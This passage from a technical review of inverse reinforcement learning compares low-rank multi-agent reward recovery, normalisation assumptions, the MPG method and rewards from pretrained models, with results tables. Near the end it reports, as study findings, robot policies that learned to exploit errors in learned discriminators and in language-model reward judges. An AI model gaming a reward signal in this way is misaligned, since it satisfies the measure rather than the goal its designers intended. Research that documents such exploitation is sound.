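
The researchers compared the methods in three simulations. In the driving task, agents differed in how they valued speed, collisions, the distance to the car ahead and lane changes. In the navigation task, agents walked through four rooms and collected objects of four colours. In the recommendation task, simulated users chose among items on four topics and lost interest in a topic after five to eight clicks. None of the methods received these features.

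The table shows the correlation between the recovered and true rewards in states that an agent had never visited but others had. There were 128 agents with randomly drawn preferences, and each recorded either 500 or 100 decisions:

| Method | Driving, 500 | Navigation, 500 | Recommendation, 500 | Driving, 100 | Navigation, 100 | Recommendation, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
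| Separate (GenPQR) | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Four groups | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Low-rank fitting did best in every case except driving with 500 decisions, where it tied with using four groups. With 500 decisions, its lead over separate fitting was largest in the recommendation task, where users rarely stay with a topic long enough to show what they would do after tiring of it. With 100 decisions, its lead was largest in driving. Separate fitting had a slightly negative correlation there, so its guesses about unvisited states were worse than random ones.

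A second comparison used smaller populations, with five agents in driving and eight in the other tasks. It included merged fitting, which puts everyone in one group:

| Method | Driving, 100 | Navigation, 100 | Recommendation, 100 | Driving, 10,000 | Navigation, 10,000 | Recommendation, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Four groups | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
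| As many groups as agents | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Low-rank | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Merged fitting barely improved with a hundred times more data. Grouping did not match low-rank fitting at any number of groups tested. In the recommendation task, low-rank fitting with 100 decisions per user beat every version of grouping with 10,000 decisions per user. That comparison is rough, since users with more data leave fewer states unvisited.

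These simulations suit the low-rank method because the agents' rewards were weighted sums of four features and most of the agents did not fall into distinct groups. For the grouping method, the researchers adapted the EM method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, since the original needs known features and dynamics. They left out PEMIRL and similar methods because those require a simulator. They also did not test a penalty on distance from the mean, which would have shown how much individual predictions improve over average ones.

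Adding more agents did not make the rewards more accurate. As the number of agents rose from 8 to 128, with 500 decisions each, the low-rank method's correlation stayed at 0.78 in recommendation and fell slightly in driving, from 0.91 to 0.88. This is probably because eight agents already provided enough data to learn the patterns, and each agent's weights still depended on its own decisions.

Agents who arrive later do benefit from a larger initial population. The researchers also learned the patterns from one set of agents, froze those patterns and fitted only the weights of new agents. Increasing the first set from 8 to 128 agents raised the new agents' correlation by about 0.15. With the grouping method, the same increase lowered it by about 0.25.

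### Changed recommendations and computing time

To test reward transfer, Tran and colleagues made each user's favourite topic appear less often among the recommendations. This pushed users towards states they had rarely or never visited. Policies trained on the low-rank rewards earned the highest share of the best possible return across these changes.

The return from low-rank rewards did not fall measurably as users spent more time in unfamiliar states. For every ten percentage points of extra time there, the return fell by 17.6 points with separate GenPQR rewards and by 17.1 points with IQ-Learn, which learns $Q$ values directly and derives the reward from them. The researchers ran this test only in the recommendation task. In the other two tasks, plausible changes to the environment did not lead agents into sufficiently unfamiliar states, and approximate planning would have made the results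 hard to interpret.

The method also saves computation when there are many agents. Its running time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, so 16 times as many agents took about 1.8 times as long. The time for separate fitting grew almost in proportion to $N$. With 128 agents, low-rank fitting was about 13 times faster than separate GenPQR in driving, six times faster in navigation and four times faster in recommendation.

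### A normalisation that has to be true

Filling every gap in the table would recover the agents' policies, but not their true rewards. Recovering the rewards also requires the normalisation, and Tran and colleagues assume that the same $\mu$ and $g$ are correct for every agent. In their experiments, they used a uniform $\mu$ and $g = 0$, and converted the true rewards to fit this condition before scoring the results. The reward correlations therefore don't show what happens when the condition is false.

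The normalisation is wrong for many natural rewards. Suppose a commuter enjoys being in a park, whatever they do there. Their rewards in the park then average more than zero, which the normalisation rules out, so the method has to attribute their visits to a liking for the actions that lead to the park. The normalisation is nearly the opposite of AIRL's assumption that rewards depend only on the state. If that assumption were true, $g(s)$ would have to equal the reward, so the analyst would need to know the reward already to choose the correct normalisation.

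Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the choice makes no difference when comparing policies in the original environment under the original discount factor. Even $\log \pi$ can serve as the reward in that case. The choice can matter when the dynamics change, as in the two-state example with the blocked exit. Tran and colleagues' method is meant for that situation.

The same warning applies to the economists' usual anchor of zero, which *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes as "not innocuous". In *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, Gao (2026) gives a general test, under which a forecast does not depend on the normalisation only if every equivalent version of the model produces the same forecast. The blocked-exit forecast fails this test. Analysts can test their own forecasts by repeating the calculation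 with several plausible normalisations.

Interactions between agents make the problem worse. Tran and colleagues give the example of commuters with different views on speed, cost and crowding, who choose new routes after a train line closes. Crowding depends on the routes other commuters choose, but the method treats each agent as acting alone. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models in which firms respond to one another, reports that some forecasts the data can determine for a single decision-maker cannot be determined in a game.

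An analyst can sometimes estimate the normalisation instead of assuming it. Van der Laan and colleagues consider a second dataset that records states and outcomes but not actions, such as patients' conditions and how well they did under standard care. If the outcomes measure the reward and the same policy produced both datasets, the average outcome in each state gives $g(s)$, with the observed policy as $\mu$. In a simulation with 20 actions, they added 5,000 such trajectories to 2,500 ordinary ones. The mean squared error of the rewards was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used a correct anchor and no outcome data. Applying this to many agents with different preferences would generally require outcome data for each agent and a version of the low-rank method that lets the normalisation differ between agents.

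## Using related demonstrations without access to their environments

PEMIRL, SMILe and the meta-learning version of AIRL can adapt to a new task from very little data, but they first have to run a policy in the environment of every training task. Access to those environments can be harder to get than demonstrations. For example, a company may have recordings of robots cleaning a hundred homes but be unable to rebuild those homes for a new robot to practise in. Tran and colleagues' low-rank method learns rewards without running a policy, but only for agents that share one environment.

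In *Generalize and Guide*, Ziyi Liu and Grace Zhang present MPG (multitask discriminator proximity-guided IRL), which learns a new task from a few demonstrations of it and many labelled demonstrations of related tasks. MPG interacts only with the new task's environment. The tasks can have different rewards and dynamics, but their states and actions must have the same format.

Liu and Zhang focus mainly on variation within a task. A drawer may be in a different place each time, so five demonstrations of opening it can't cover every case. A reward function fitted to those five may fail to reward good actions when the drawer has moved, and may give no guidance once the robot strays from the demonstrated paths. MPG's reward has a separate part for each of these problems.

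### Recognising the demonstrated task

A discriminator $d(\tau, s, a)$ takes a demonstration $\tau$, a state and an action. It estimates the probability that the state and action come from an expert at the task shown in $\tau$. It learns from three kinds of example:

- a demonstration paired with a state and action from the same task, with a target output of 1;
- a demonstration paired with a state and action from a different task, with a target output of 0;
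- a demonstration paired with a state and action from the policy in training, with a target output of 0.

The usual loss for such a classifier is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same task}}[\log d] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{different task}}[\log(1-d)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1-d)].$$

The paper instead prints $\log(1-d)$ for the first kind of example and $\log d$ for the other two, without the minus signs. Minimising this also pushes $d$ in the right directions, but it has no minimum between 0 and 1. If experts and the policy took some action equally often, the usual loss would be lowest at an intermediate score, while the printed one would push the score to 0 or 1. Liu and Zhang describe their loss as a binary classification loss, so they may well have used the usual form.

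In the block-stacking experiment, the new task was to put a purple block on a blue one. The related demonstrations showed purple on green, black on blue and green on white. The discriminator can learn from these that a demonstration shows which block to pick up and where to put it. It can then give a high score to grasping the purple block even when the block starts somewhere new.

### Estimating the distance to expert states

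The other part of the reward is a proximity function $p(s)$, which estimates how many steps the robot needs to get from state $s$ to a state that experts visit. Despite its name, its value rises with distance. Each step adds $\zeta = 0.001$, so a state 30 steps away should have a value of 0.03.

The method records the policy's moves and looks for the function that solves

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}\big[p(s_t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta, \qquad p(s_e) = 0,$$

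for every recorded move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and every expert state $s_e$. The constraint on neighbouring states means that a state can be at most one step further away than the state that follows it.

Maximising the distance gives the *shortest* path because every recorded path sets an upper limit. Suppose the policy has found two paths from a state to the experts' states, one of 3 steps and one of 10. Their constraints limit $p$ to 0.003 and 0.010, so the largest value that satisfies both is 0.003. Liu and Zhang compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain goes taut first. But if moves are partly random, a lucky move sets a limit just as a reliable one does, so the estimate can be too low.

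A neural network can't satisfy every constraint exactly, so training replaces them with penalties:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}\Big[p(s_t) - \alpha\big(p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1}) - \zeta\big)^+\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lvert p(s_e)\rvert\big],$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 5$.

A handful of demonstrations provides few expert states, so MPG also counts a state the policy reaches as an expert state if its discriminator score exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the environment. This is how the related tasks help the proximity function, but a wrong score from the discriminator can draw the robot towards the wrong place.

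### The combined reward

The full reward for a move is

$$r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = d(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $d$ is the discriminator's score given a demonstration of the new task, and $\lambda = 100$. Moving one step closer to the experts' states therefore adds 0.1 and moving one step away subtracts 0.1, while the discriminator contributes at most 1.

The proximity term is a potential-based shaping term with $\Phi = -\lambda p$, except that it lacks the discount factor. If $p$ were fixed and the discount factor close to 1, the term would mainly affect how quickly the policy learns, not which policy is best. The discriminator provides the information about what the task is.

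MPG starts with a policy copied from the few demonstrations of the new task, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the new task's environment and record its moves.
2. Update the discriminator.
3. Update the proximity function.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the combined reward, with a penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions.

### Nine navigation and manipulation tasks

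Liu and Zhang tested MPG in simulation on a maze, block stacking and seven other tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The agent's starting point varied in the maze, and the blocks' positions varied in stacking. In the other seven tasks, the object, the table and the arm all moved between attempts, and there were distracting objects. The maze and stacking each had three related tasks, and the other seven each had ten, with 200 demonstrations per related task.

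The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five random seeds, for MPG and for whichever of nine other methods did best on that task:

| Task | Demonstrations of the task | MPG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1 | 96.0 (goal proximity) |
| Block stacking | 25 | 61.6 | 25.9 (GAIL) |
| Open drawer | 5 | 94.1 | 66.4 (transformer cloning) |
| Lock door | 10 | 57.6 | 52.0 (conditioned cloning) |
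| Unlock door | 5 | 78.6 | 61.4 (conditioned cloning) |
| Slide plate back | 5 | 63.9 | 35.5 (GAIL) |
| Open door | 2 | 97.0 | 50.2 (GAIL) |
| Pull lever | 25 | 93.2 | 52.2 (GAIL) |
| Press button behind wall | 10 | 90.5 | 69.0 (conditioned cloning) |
| Average | | 81.2 | 56.5 |

Goal proximity rewards progress along the demonstrated paths. The two cloning methods copy actions from all the tasks, and the conditioned one also takes a demonstration as input.

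MPG averaged 81.2%, which was 40.5 percentage points more than the next best method, conditioned cloning, at 40.7%. GAIL averaged 35.9%, AIRL trained on all the tasks 26.1% and PEMIRL 11.0%. The paper also gives a lead of 24.7 points, which is the difference between the two averages in the last row of the table. This figure compares MPG with the best of the nine other methods on each task, which someone choosing among them would have to know in advance, so it is a much harder standard than conditioned cloning alone.

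Five seeds leave a lot of uncertainty about individual tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for MPG and the best other method are clearly separate only for opening the drawer and opening the door. For locking the door, MPG's interval extends almost 32 points either side of its average. The main evidence for MPG is that it has the highest average on eight of the nine tasks.

Practising on a poor reward seems to have made the policies worse. Cloning the new task's demonstrations, with no practice and no related data, averaged 37.2%. GAIL, AIRL and three other methods started from a cloned policy and then practised on their own rewards, but all five averaged less than 37.2%.

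### Why PEMIRL did badly

PEMIRL, which infers a context variable from a demonstration, had an advantage over MPG because it could train in the related tasks' environments. Liu and Zhang attribute its 11.0% score to the demands of this meta-training within a fixed budget. This is plausible, since Yu and colleagues trained PEMIRL for about 32 million steps in their simple point maze, while the training curves for MPG end after 6 to 12 million. PEMIRL also had to divide its training among several tasks, although only one counted towards the score.

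The comparison disadvantaged PEMIRL in two other ways. It was the only method that didn't start from a cloned policy, because cloning can't train a policy that depends on an inferred context. It also assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics, which was not true of the seven tasks with moving tables and arms. The result is good evidence that PEMIRL is a poor choice for learning one new task quickly, but we can infer little from it about whether PEMIRL suits an analyst who can run the full training and expects many new tasks.

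### The effect of more data

More demonstrations of the new task usually helped, up to a point. Success at locking the door rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 5 to 25. Five demonstrations were enough for 80% success on the button task. Success at stacking blocks and sliding the plate levelled off at around 60%, and Liu and Zhang suggest that improving it further requires a better reward function or a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

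Adding related tasks helped less. In block stacking, success improved when the number of tasks rose from two to four but not from four to eight, and for the lever it was almost the same with 5 tasks as with 18. The related data still mattered, since results in most environments fell to about the level of the proximity function alone when Liu and Zhang removed them. On all five tasks they examined, the full reward also did better than either of its parts.

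MPG's advantage shrinks when demonstrations of the new task are plentiful. With the original 2 to 25 demonstrations, it averaged 74% on five tasks, compared with 32% for cloning, GAIL and SQIL, a method that rewards only the demonstrated actions. With 200 demonstrations, the averages on the same tasks were 85% and 70%, so the lead fell from 42 points to 15. This may be partly because SQIL had an easier version of the tasks in the larger test, where only the object's position varied. Liu and Zhang see no clear advantage for MPG with 200 demonstrations.

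MPG did about as well with 2 to 25 demonstrations as the other methods did with 200. For the robot-arm tasks with ten related tasks each, a rough estimate is that this saves at most 198 demonstrations per new task, but the related data contain 2,000. Collecting those data specially would reduce the total number of demonstrations only after at least 11 new tasks. Each new task also takes millions of steps of practice, so in most cases the analyst would still need a simulator for it.

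### A reward that works only during training

The experiments measured success, but not whether the learned reward agreed with a true reward. They also didn't test reward transfer, and MPG is poorly suited to it. Liu and Zhang state that the reward can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch because it was trained alongside the old one.

The discriminator's loss shows why. With the usual form of the loss and unlimited data, its score for the new task would be

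$$d = \frac{e}{e + o + q},$$

where $e$, $o$ and $q$ are how often the state and action occur among the task's experts, the other tasks' experts and the current policy. Consider a move that only this task's experts make. It scores 1 while the policy never makes it, but 0.5 once the policy makes it as often as they do. The task hasn't changed, but the reward for doing it correctly has halved.

The score also depends on which other tasks are in the dataset. If experts at every task lower the gripper equally often in some state, that move scores at most 0.5, however important it is. MSRD puts behaviour the demonstrators share into a shared task reward, whereas MPG's discriminator gives it a lower score. The discriminator's score reflects what distinguishes one task from the others, which can be enough to guide a policy but does not measure what the demonstrator values.

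Freezing the reward would not solve the problem. DVD, one of the other methods, trains a similar discriminator on the demonstrations alone and then keeps it fixed. It averaged 14.6%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to policies that learned to exploit the discriminator's errors. MPG avoids this by correcting the discriminator whenever the policy finds a new way to get a high score. But these corrections also tie the reward to that policy, so if the robot's dynamics changed, the analyst would have to train both again. MPG makes better use of practice than imitation does, but it doesn't provide a lasting description of the goal, which is usually why people choose IRL.

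### Pretrained models instead of related demonstrations

MPG's related demonstrations must come from the same kind of robot and setting. Liu and Zhang hope that large pretrained language and vision models can relax this requirement. Such models contain general information about objects and tasks, which can serve as a prior on rewards.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to demonstrations with many different preferences. A simulated robot arm delivered a mug, and each demonstration came with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered for that instruction. The researchers then trained one reward network by maximum entropy IRL, with a penalty if its output changed when an irrelevant number changed. The method did up to 15% better than earlier IRL methods that take instructions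 as input, with up to 4.7 times less data. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as computer code from demonstrations without instructions.

Other methods use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to decide whether a robot has succeeded. A policy will learn to repeat whatever the model wrongly counts as success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, reduced these mistakes by automatically rewording the model's instructions to suit a few demonstrations. On a task of moving a can, false positives fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of real successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Both figures come from the three demonstrations used to choose the wording, so the error rate on a new policy's behaviour could be higher. The new wording still raised policies' success rates by up to 40% in simulation.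 Unlike ordinary IRL, the method needs a person to mark when each demonstration succeeds.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, used no demonstrations of the new task, only a description in words. They trained a model on more than 40,000 videos to estimate a robot's progress and used its estimates as the reward. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. When GPT-5 and Gemini provided the rewards, policies reached that level on only 7 and 5 tasks respectively, mainly because they learned to exploit those models' errors. Performance can also vary greatly between settings. *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026) presents a method that needs just two labelled images for each stage of a task. The method led to almost perfect success in a small gridworld, but a simulated humanoid failed to learn to stand up.

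A pretrained model can also produce a reward that can be reused to train new policies. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short program that computes progress from the movements of objects, and tuned it on five demonstrations. On simulated tasks, the program's ranking of good and bad attempts correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by the simulator's own reward, compared with 0.53 for the best competing method. The researchers then used the same program, unchanged, to train new policies on a real robot that had to open a box. After they moved the box, turned the camera or substituted a different box, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts within half an hour of training, compared with 0 to 10 for the best competing method. However, the program adds shaping to a success signal that the analyst already has, so it does not have to infer the goal.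 It serves the same purpose as MPG's proximity function, but does not replace MPG's discriminator.
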